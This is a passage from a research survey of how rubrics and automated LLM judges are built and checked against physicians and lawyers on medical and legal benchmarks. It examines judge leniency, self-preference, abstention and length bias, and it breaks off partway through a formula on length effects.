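The type of task may help explain why o3 did better here than models did on RubricBench. The study assessed only whether a note recorded the appointment accurately, and the transcript and patient record contain most of what a model needs to write criteria for that. The interest rate question required someone to notice what was missing. Rubrics for health advice often need outside knowledge, such as which foods a Kenyan patient can afford.

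### When models draft and experts approve

Many projects use both experts and models. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, a model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then writes detailed criteria based on the draft and gives each a weight from 1 to 10, and another expert reviews the result.

In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have models write the criteria. Experts supply general guidance on evidence, calculations and points, and screen a list of 200 types of financial task. For each new question, one model researches the expected values and writes the criteria, and a model from another company checks the sources and repeats the calculations. Ordinary code enforces rules, such as giving more than half of the points to the results the user asked for. A person steps in when a rubric fails these checks.

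In-house analysts preferred these rubrics in a blind review. On three finance benchmarks, the rubrics' scores tracked scores from expert rubrics as closely as the best competing method's scores did. This arrangement lets experts influence many rubrics they will never read, but a mistake in their guidance can affect all of those rubrics.

If experts only approve a finished draft, they can overlook missing criteria, just as they can overlook situations that a test generator left out. On RubricBench, even the most complete model-written drafts lacked about half of the human criteria. The teaching consultants whom Szymanski and colleagues observed had little time to spot gaps in the developers' draft. None of these studies compared experts who approved a draft with experts who wrote their own criteria first, so the size of this effect is unknown.

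As with answer keys, experts can write down the criteria they consider most important before they see a draft. The list can be short. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy on RubricBench with two human-written criteria per task, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics. A model can then suggest additions, and the experts can decide which to keep.

The process needs one more step to handle criteria drift. The experts can read a trial batch of responses, revise the criteria and record their reasons, then lock the criteria and grade a new batch. This would also suit an organisation with a legal duty to set its thresholds before testing. If the experts find a failure in the second batch that their criteria don't cover, they can report it separately and add a criterion for the next test, without changing the current score.

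## Do automated judges fail the same medical answers as physicians?

After experts set the criteria for a medical test, an automated judge now often applies them to each answer, because one test can require tens of thousands of decisions per model. The best judges agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, at least on some tasks. But they can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, and high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on safety.

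### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench is the best-known example of this division of labour. Physicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets them. The benchmark contains 5,000 medical scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

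Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors and safety risks. The score for a case is:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

The rubric for the ear infection case gives eight points for urging immediate care and one each for asking about other symptoms and using plain language. Suppose it also takes away eight for saying it is safe to wait. A reply that asks about symptoms in plain language but says waiting is safe then scores (1 + 1 − 8) / 10, or −60%, and lowers the average for the whole test. So the physicians decide what matters and how much, while the judge decides only which criteria the reply meets. Whoever uses the score still has to choose a pass threshold.

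OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated this check with another judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B. The data consist of 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. The physicians' macro F1 against one another was 0.672, and Gemma's against the physicians was 0.698.

Two judges that both pass this check can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 percentage points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest cases, but 6.4 points lower on the set that uses only HealthBench's "consensus" criteria. Differences between the replies may explain some of this. Because the difference changes direction, adding or subtracting a fixed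 number can't correct for it. The physicians' labels cover only the consensus criteria, so the check provides no direct evidence about the rest.

A judge can also apply a criterion correctly and reach a bad verdict because the criterion is wrong. When Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric took away eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded seven points for telling the user to stop a medicine and took away ten for the same advice. Comparing the judge with physicians who apply the same rubric won't reveal such mistakes.

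OpenAI's 2026 benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, focuses on what clinicians ask ChatGPT for at work: advice about a patient's care, help with documents and answers to questions about medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, which should catch more contradictions. The benchmark has only 525 cases. Its score is adjusted for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), because length can influence automated judges. Two replies that meet the same criteria can therefore receive different scores if one is much longer.

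Some of the cases were selected because they were hard for OpenAI's own models, so a benchmark score doesn't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 does better on the benchmark than physicians with unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That comparison is fair only if the judge applies the same standard to physicians' and models' replies. If the judge gives extra credit for a style that models use more often than physicians, it will raise the models' scores relative to the physicians' even when the medical advice is equally good.

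### Why a judge can seem to agree better than a physician

Studies often measure how frequently a judge agrees with a panel's final verdict and compare that with how frequently two physicians agree with each other. This comparison favors the judge because a panel's verdict removes some of its members' individual mistakes.

Suppose three physicians and an automated judge each give the right verdict 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two physicians will agree on 74.5% of answers (0.85² + 0.15²). The majority of the three will be right about 94% of the time, and the judge will agree with it on about 81% of answers. The judge looks better than the physicians only because it is compared with the majority, which is right more often than a single physician.

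Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, avoided this problem. Five models filled in the missing term in German medical flashcards, and ten physicians and nine automated judges marked the answers correct or incorrect. All the physicians graded the same 200 questions. For a fair comparison, the researchers held out one physician at a time and measured that person's agreement with the majority of the other nine.

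Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged a kappa of 0.612, while agreement between a single physician and the rest of the panel averaged 0.709. The second figure is the fairer benchmark for automated judges, because they were also compared with the panel. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to it at 0.694. GPT-5.4 Mini fell well short at 0.616, though that score would match the physicians' pairwise average. The weakest judge reached only 0.327.

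These short answers came with a reference answer, so they were much easier to grade than a conversation with a worried parent. The same caution applies to Hisada and colleagues' comparison for Japan. All nine of their judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, agreed with the final verdicts better (F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851) than two physicians agreed with each other before discussing their differences (0.756). This is evidence that the judges were useful, but not that they graded better than a physician.

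### Three judges and five medical tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of physician and automated grading. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven earlier studies. Three leading models then graded the answers using the published rubrics.

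The comparison covered five tasks. The first was to list possible diagnoses for a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored from 0 to 5. The second used a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning that gave points for the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other three covered decisions about tests and treatment, the quality of consultation notes, and diagnoses for real emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

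A judge agreed with the physicians if its score was within one point on the 0 to 5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks:

| Task | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19 points) | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Tests and treatment | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
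| Emergency diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |

No judge matched the physicians on every task. Claude did best on three tasks but worst on the other two. The physicians' figures use only answers that at least two of them had scored, while the judges were compared with a final or average score, which is easier to match. Claude's small lead on consultation notes therefore doesn't mean that it grades them better than a physician.

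The 19-point rubric caused the largest disagreements. Even physicians scored within 10% of each other only two-thirds of the time, but their differences were mostly small. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for Gemini, 0.54 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Claude.

### Are judges too lenient or too harsh?

Whether an automated judge fails the same medical answers as physicians depends on which model is the judge. In Buckley and colleagues' study, physicians gave an average score of 74% on the diagnostic reasoning task. Gemini also gave 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%, although the three models graded the same answers with the same rubric. If the pass threshold were 70%, a typical answer would pass with Gemini as the judge and fail with Claude.

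All three judges were harsher than the physicians on the published diagnostic cases, where the physicians gave an average of 88% and Claude gave 71%. But Claude was slightly more lenient than the physicians on the emergency cases, averaging 82% to their 78%, and Gemini was more lenient on consultation notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict in one test will be strict in another.

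Averaging the three judges' scores didn't solve the problem. On the diagnostic reasoning task, the average agreed with physicians 44% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because two of the judges were too harsh. Combining judges helps when their mistakes cancel out, but here most of the mistakes were in the same direction.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, found an even larger difference in strictness between physicians and an automated judge. Physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 medical cases. For 250 of the cases, two separate groups of physicians graded answers from 11 models, making 82,500 decisions per group. The answers met 51.0% of the criteria according to one group and 54.3% according to the other. When GPT-5.1 graded the same answers, the figure was only 36.9%.

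GPT-5.1 still had a respectable macro F1 of 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against the other, while the two groups averaged 0.772 against each other. GPT-5.1 failed many more criteria than the physicians did, but these scores don't reveal that. This difference had a smaller effect on rankings. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and a judge trained on physicians' decisions agreed on four of the top five models.

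The difference between graders matters more when an answer must reach a threshold to earn credit. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10 of the 30 criteria because physicians' answers met about that many on average when other physicians graded them. But GPT-5.1 grades the models' answers, and it is harsher than the physicians. If it accepts criteria about 72% as often as physicians do (36.9/51.0), an answer that physicians would credit with 13 criteria gets about nine and earns no credit.

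The researchers chose GPT-5.1 as the judge partly because its strictness gives a cautious estimate, and they say their threshold isn't a rule for clinical use. Strictness is a reasonable precaution if the judge fails more of the dangerous answers, but it is less useful if the judge fails good answers for making a required point indirectly. The overall percentage of criteria met doesn't show which of these is happening.

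### Training a judge on a few dozen cases

Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron on the physicians' scores so that it would score answers more like they did. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on a single powerful graphics processor, so patients' records don't have to leave the building.

The training used between 2 and 46 cases per task. Each case could supply many examples because several people and models had answered it. For the 19-point rubric, two cases supplied 93 scored answers. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This reduces the risk that a model will memorise a few examples or lose its other abilities.

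Most answers in the collection had high scores, so a judge could learn to give high scores to nearly everything and still agree with physicians most of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the answers with low and middling scores during training, up to five times each. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes stayed similar, but the weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

Training improved PrecepTron's agreement with physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the published diagnostic cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, the same rate as between physicians. On the 19-point rubric, it rose from 46% to 61%, about twice the figure for Claude or GPT-5 but below Gemini's. The largest remaining gap was for tests and treatment, where PrecepTron agreed with physicians 80% of the time and physicians agreed with each other 95%.

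The researchers also tried changing only the prompt, using the same training cases. Showing Qwen3-32B five scored answers helped on some tasks but reduced agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic method that rewrites the prompt and keeps the version whose scores best match the physicians' reduced agreement on tests and treatment from 72% to 63%.

One plausible reason is that the physicians followed scoring habits that the rubric doesn't describe. A rubric can give a point for evidence supporting a diagnosis without specifying how much evidence is enough. Dozens of scored answers give some indication of how much the physicians required, but five may give very little. But the team tested these prompting methods only on Qwen3-32B, so examples might help a stronger model more.

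Training also determines whose standard the judge applies. PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by physicians. But its training scores came from the physicians who had graded those studies, so this is evidence that it learned their standards, not independent evidence that their verdicts were right. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the panel's biases.

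A health service could have its own clinicians score a small set of answers and train an automated judge on them. The Kenyan service in Mittal and colleagues' project, for example, could include answers about vaginal bleeding that its clinical lead had graded. The researchers suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers, including poor ones, each scored by at least two physicians. They also warn that a judge checked on someone else's task still needs to be checked on your own.

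### High scores from the first few words

Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron for an experiment that would have taken physicians far too long. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of a case, had PrecepTron score the answer, and repeated this with more and more of the text. The published diagnostic cases were from 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that GPT-5 had seen them in training.

A typical published case is about 1,080 words long. After reading roughly the first 40 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases. By the same stage, it earned at least 80% of the points on four of five questions about tests and treatment. It also reached 80% on all four diagnostic reasoning cases.

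In one of those cases, the text broke off after saying that a 63-year-old woman had worsening fatigue and did not feel normal. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, anaemia from hidden bleeding, and depression. The list did not include the actual diagnosis, pernicious anaemia, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B12. The answer still earned at least 80% of the points because the rubric mostly rewards a well-organised discussion of possible diagnoses and next steps.

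Lenient judging could be part of the explanation. PrecepTron gave full marks to a list of heart rhythm and thyroid problems for a woman who had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart. The researchers call this a borderline judgement, but the correct diagnosis isn't among the three they print. PrecepTron was also trained on answers to complete cases, so it may agree with physicians less often on answers based on a few words.

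But a better judge would not remove the whole effect. With the same judge, GPT-5's success rate after about 40 words was 42% when the correct diagnosis could be anywhere among its ten guesses, 14% when it had to be among the first three, and 12% when it had to be first. Most of the early success therefore depended on giving full credit for any correct guess among the ten, and physicians who followed that rule would also have to pass a lucky guess.

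The questions can also give away too much. One is whether to give a patient blood products before or after a procedure, and a model can write a good general answer with little information about the patient. If no rubric criterion depends on later facts, such as a test result that rules out the obvious diagnosis, neither a physician nor a model applying the rubric can determine whether the system would have taken them into account. Buckley and colleagues recommend revealing a case in stages and giving credit for changing an answer when new information calls for it.

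### Criteria from another country

Hisada and colleagues show how a judge can fail good advice by following a criterion written for another country. One HealthBench case about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, requires the reply to give a Brazilian emergency number. A machine translation into Japanese kept that requirement, even though the ambulance number in Japan is 119.

The researchers collected 54 replies to the Japanese conversation from 18 models. None met the translated criterion, but 48 met the corrected one. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, scored 51% with the translated rubric and 84% with the corrected one.

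Across all cases where the conversation stayed the same, correcting or rewording a criterion changed 17.7% of the verdicts on the same replies. Some of these changes came from inconsistent grading, since regrading the same reply with an unchanged criterion changed the verdict 7.3% of the time, or about two verdicts on average in a case with 25 criteria. The models' overall scores rose by only 2.7 percentage points with the Japanese rubrics because many of the changes cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to suspect the criteria.

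### Judges that favour their own answers and rarely abstain

Philipp and colleagues also checked whether judges grade their own answers higher. They compared the grade a model gave its own answer with the average grade that models from other families gave the same answer. Four of the five models graded their own answers higher, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, and the fifth graded its own lower. Differences of this size are enough to affect a ranking, since the physicians' grades put the best and second-best models in the test only 9.4 points apart.

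Buckley and colleagues found no consistent preference of this kind in Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. They tested larger models on longer answers with detailed rubrics, so either the models or the tasks could explain the difference. A team can avoid any such preference by using a judge from a different model family than the system under test, but this doesn't protect against mistakes that all families share.

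Most judges also abstained less often than physicians. In the German study, graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained in no more than about 0.5% of all cases, and the two that agreed best with physicians never abstained.

When a physician abstains, someone else knows to check the answer, but a judge that always reaches a verdict gives no such warning. The two smallest models abstained more often, at 4.2% and 6.4%, but not consistently more on hard questions, so their abstentions were a poor guide to which answers needed a physician.

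### Why safety criteria need their own check

Most of these figures average over many criteria. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) instead compared a judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with physicians on each criterion separately. Six physicians rated AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases from 0 to 3. For each criterion, a program tried many versions of the judge's instructions on one set of cases, and the researchers tested the best version on different cases.

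The table gives the average difference between the judge's score and a physician's on those new cases:

| Criterion | Starting instructions | Improved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Plan for tests and treatment | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

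Across all nine criteria in the study, the judge's average error fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The judge improved on factual accuracy but not on safety, where its error rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. An error of about one point is serious on this scale, where 2 means a mostly adequate answer and 1 means a major deficiency. We also can't tell from this figure whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh, which is what a hospital would most want to know about safety.

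Bokov and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with similar findings. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Combining the judges' verdicts helped only a little. Shi and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested machine-written code) studied real patient cases and found that the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

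A high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement about safety. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 decisions, of which 40 concern safety. It agrees with physicians on 95% of the other 960 but on only half of the safety decisions. Its overall agreement is (912 + 20) / 1,000, or 93.2%. A team that required 90% agreement would approve the judge, even though a coin toss would agree with physicians on safety just as often.

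Reporting agreement for safety alone is better but still not enough, because a judge that passes every reply scores well when unsafe replies are rare. Teams need the judge's recall for unsafe replies (the share it catches) and the share of safe replies it wrongly fails, since a judge that fails every reply has perfect recall.

Safety scores for the tested systems can mislead in the same way. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. The models' average safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, but when determining how far the cancer had spread, the typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases.

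A small set of unsafe replies gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a judge catches all 20 replies that physicians failed, it could still miss up to about 14% of such replies in the long run, because a judge with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 60 unsafe replies and no misses, the limit falls to about 5%. Ordinary conversations may contain very few unsafe replies, so a team will usually have to collect or write them on purpose, such as one telling the mother that the clinic can wait until morning. It will also need physicians to grade them before it relies on the judge.

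## Do automated judges fail the same legal work as lawyers?

Automated judges often agree with lawyers when a rubric or sample answer spells out what good work contains, but they can give high marks to work that lawyers would reject, especially if it looks professional. As in medicine, they are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. The comparison also depends on how lawyers record their opinions.

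### A Polish exam that three models failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam in which they write a judgment on a case study in two hours. The judgment is scored out of 100 points and fails if it earns fewer than 50 or contains a cardinal error, a mistake serious enough to disqualify the candidate whatever the score.

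Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models take this exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model. Unlike human candidates, the models could search laws and earlier rulings. The official examining committee graded their judgments and failed all three. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis:

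| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: committee / judge | Claude: committee / judge | Bielik: committee / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

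The committee and the automated judge gave GPT-4.1 similar scores for structure, logic and language. Their totals differed by 51 points, 50 of which came from legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. The committee found that the models cited provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist, and that GPT-4.1 invented a problem that was not in the case. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, but the automated judge still gave the judgment 15 of the 20 points for structure.

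The judge also barely distinguished between the three. Its totals were within five points of each other, while the committee's spanned 29. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked convincing at first even to the committee, which found the faults on closer reading.

The test covered only three answers to one case and used a judge model that is now old. The committee graded the answers after the human candidates' exam was over, so it probably knew that machines had written them. In the published account of its feedback, Claude wrongly named one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 wrongly named several instead of one, which is contradictory because both were deciding the same case. But these problems are unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

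The pass threshold also differed. The judge's eight criteria did not mention cardinal errors, so it had no instruction to apply the rule that would have disqualified all three judgments. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, that nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught these failures. It might not have, because a judge that doesn't detect a nonexistent provision can't count it as a cardinal error.

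### Checking one legal issue at a time

GPT-4o had to score each answer's use of the law out of 30. Graders can answer smaller questions more consistently. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned about 24,000 Korean court judgments into rubrics that divide a case into issues.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy demand payment after a death. They win only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether it was external depends on the cause: choking would count, but an existing illness would not. A language model extracts this tree of issues from the court's judgment, along with the court's conclusion on each. The system under test receives the facts and predicts the outcome. A judge then checks whether its reasoning covers each issue and reaches the same conclusion as the court. The score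 is:

score = 5*F* + 2*c*/*N* + 3*k*/*N*

*F* is 1 if the system predicts the court's final order and 0 if it doesn't. *N* is the number of issues below the main claim, *c* is the number the system covers, and *k* is the number it covers and decides correctly. A system that predicts the right order, covers three of four issues, and gets two of them right scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8 out of 10.

The court decides the right answer, a model divides it into issues, and the researchers decide how much each part counts. The researchers also checked and corrected the 300 cases they used for testing. Practising lawyers took part only as graders.

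Two groups of licensed lawyers graded answers to 44 cases, and their scores agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Alpha is similar to kappa, and this version gives more weight to large differences in scores. GPT and Gemini judges reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while the smallest of the three versions tested of Gemma 3, Google's open model, reached only 0.20. Half of the score depends on the final order, which is fairly easy to check, so agreement on the individual issues may be lower than these figures.

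Lee and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that it often gave credit for issues the lawyers considered missing or wrong, but rarely denied credit the lawyers had given. The researchers explain that it accepted legal concepts that resembled the ones in the rubric but were different. Even with a detailed rubric, a judge must still distinguish between similar terms that mean different things in law.

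Automated judges also agreed more closely with each other when they checked separate issues than when they gave one overall score from 0 to 10, even though they could read the whole court judgment before giving the overall score. This comparison involved only models, so it shows that the issue rubrics made them more consistent but doesn't show that they became more accurate.

### Grading German law exams

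German law exams are useful for studying passes and failures because they have a fixed pass mark of 4 on a scale from 0 to 18. Students write a long opinion that identifies the relevant rules, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with human graders on 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working unaided, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution blind. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received a sample solution and scored each solution on ten weighted criteria.

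The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' averages. It was neither stricter nor more lenient overall, with a mean score within 0.01 points of theirs on a 100-point scale, but this was because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the 18-point scale, its grades for individual solutions differed from the reviewers' averages by a mean of 2.7 points, which is a lot when the pass mark is 4.

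The judge and the reviewers had a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution passed. If each had passed 60% of the solutions, that kappa would mean they disagreed on about 19 in every 100.

Correlation alone can't show whether an automated judge fails the right work. As Nagl points out, grades that are all three points too high would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The ranking would stay the same, but work that should fail could pass.

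The BenGER team also tested whether a judge could replace one of its five blind reviewers. For each reviewer, they compared how closely that reviewer and the judge agreed with the other reviewers. A judge qualified if it did as well as at least half of the reviewers, with a small allowance in its favour. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched three of the five reviewers and qualified, while four other judges did not.

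GPT-5.4 mini matched none of the reviewers on solutions written by language models, and the other judges also did worse on these than on human work. This seriously limits their use in tests of AI systems, where a model writes every answer. The result is uncertain because it comes from only 15 machine-written solutions and five reviewers, but it is a good reason not to rely on a judge that researchers have checked only on students' work.

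*GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on student answers that examiners had already graded. Sixteen students had answered a timed public law case and 71 a take-home criminal law case. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a four-point difference 16 times as heavily as a one-point difference.

The best agreement between models and examiners was 0.91 in public law, the same as among the human graders, and 0.60 in criminal law. Models needed a sample solution and a grading scheme to reach these scores. Without either, agreement was only 0.58 in public law and 0.31 in criminal law, according to Nagl. However, adding the same material made GPT-5.1 agree less with the examiners.

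These results don't mean that criminal law is inherently harder for models to grade. The criminal law answers were about four times as long, and students had months to write them. The instructor who graded the public law exam had also written its grading scheme, while the criminal law scheme was written later by another legal expert, based on the instructor's guidance. A model could follow that scheme faithfully and still disagree with graders who had never used it. The 0.91 is also the best result of 27 models on 16 answers to a single case, so the result may be lower on another exam.

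Combining several open models improved agreement by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Averaging did not help in Buckley and colleagues' medical study, where the judges mostly erred in the same direction.

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 81 public law cases with three automated judges, used control answers as a cheaper check. The sample solutions scored 100, while solutions to the wrong case and copies of the facts scored 0. This shows that the judges don't reward just any text that sounds legal, but not how well they grade answers near the pass mark, where their verdicts matter most.

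### Why are some judges lenient and others strict?

The Polish and Korean automated judges were too lenient because they overlooked legal errors that a lawyer would notice. One gave high marks to judgments with the form and tone of real ones, and the other treated similar legal concepts as equivalent.

Automated judges may also fail to notice when a necessary rule is missing. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about Korean fire-safety law that require two linked provisions to answer. The models were given only one of the two and could reply that the information was insufficient. GPT-4o, the same model that graded the Polish exam, chose this reply 72% of the time, and the other four chose it 43% to 54% of the time. Two of the models got worse at this after further training on legal texts, so a specialised legal model isn't necessarily a safer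 judge. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a model that answers despite a missing rule may also miss the gap when grading someone else's work.

A sample solution can make an automated judge too strict, because a judge that treats the sample as the only right answer will fail some good work. In BenGER, the judge and the human graders disagreed mostly about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the sample's. German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, even if they expected another one. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested an automated legal judge with such alternative solutions.

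Even a judge whose habits never change can be lenient on one test and strict on another. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones:

| Test of 100 answers | Lawyers fail | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bad, 20 good | 80 | 56 + 2 = 58 |
| 10 bad, 90 good | 10 | 7 + 9 = 16 |

The judge seems lenient on the first test and strict on the second. Every answer on the Polish exam was bad, so that exam could only reveal leniency. The balance between the two kinds of error will change as the tested systems improve, which is another reason to report them separately.

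### Rubric scores or preferences?

Most of these comparisons take lawyers' scores as the standard, but lawyers may be better at saying which of two documents they prefer than at scoring each one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

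Such work has no independent measure of quality, so the researchers set the quality order in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to show. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences between pairs. Each lawyer used only one of the two methods on any given task.

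The researchers combined the lawyers' judgments on each task into a ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels and no ties:

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 4

Here, *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank the lawyers gave it. The right order scores 1, swapping two neighbours scores 0.5, and the reverse order scores −1. Across the 30 tasks, preferences averaged 0.908 and rubrics averaged 0.150. Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

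The difference looks smaller in individual judgments. Lawyers chose the intended better version in 66.9% of pairs, and their rubric scores put it first in 54.2%. The rank correlation is much higher because it pools many votes, about 17 for each comparison between two levels of a task. If 17 lawyers are each right 67% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. A developer who asks one lawyer to compare two documents can expect the right answer only about 67% of the time.

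Rubrics did badly partly because an excellent analysis and a mediocre one can both mention the required clause and earn the same points for it. When the researchers compared versions at two levels on a single criterion, the versions tied about three-quarters of the time.

All eight automated judges in the study also did better with preferences. The table gives the share of pairs in which some of them put the intended better version first, with ties counting as half:

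| Grader | Preferences | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

With the rubric, GPT-5.4 did worse than a coin toss because it took more points away from the better versions. On average, it gave the intermediate, good and excellent versions 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. This left the excellent version with the lowest total, 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put the excellent version above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%, while the lawyers' rankings changed little. The better versions were longer, so they may have contained more real errors, or just more sentences for the judge to fault.

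GPT-5.4's rankings did not closely match the lawyers' with either method. The rank correlation was 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics.

### Did the lawyers prefer better work or longer work?

The main objection to this experiment is that prompting may have changed something other than quality, and it did change length. In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the version meant to be better was also longer. A program that always picked the longer version would have scored higher than every lawyer and every automated judge, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89%, compared with 67% for lawyers, doesn't show that it judges legal quality better than they do.

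Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent version, had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one, and asked lawyers who had already judged the original pair to choose again. Over 300 pairs, the share preferring the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much of the original preference was related to length, they assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

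before = 50% + *Q* + *L*

after = 50% + *Q* − *L*

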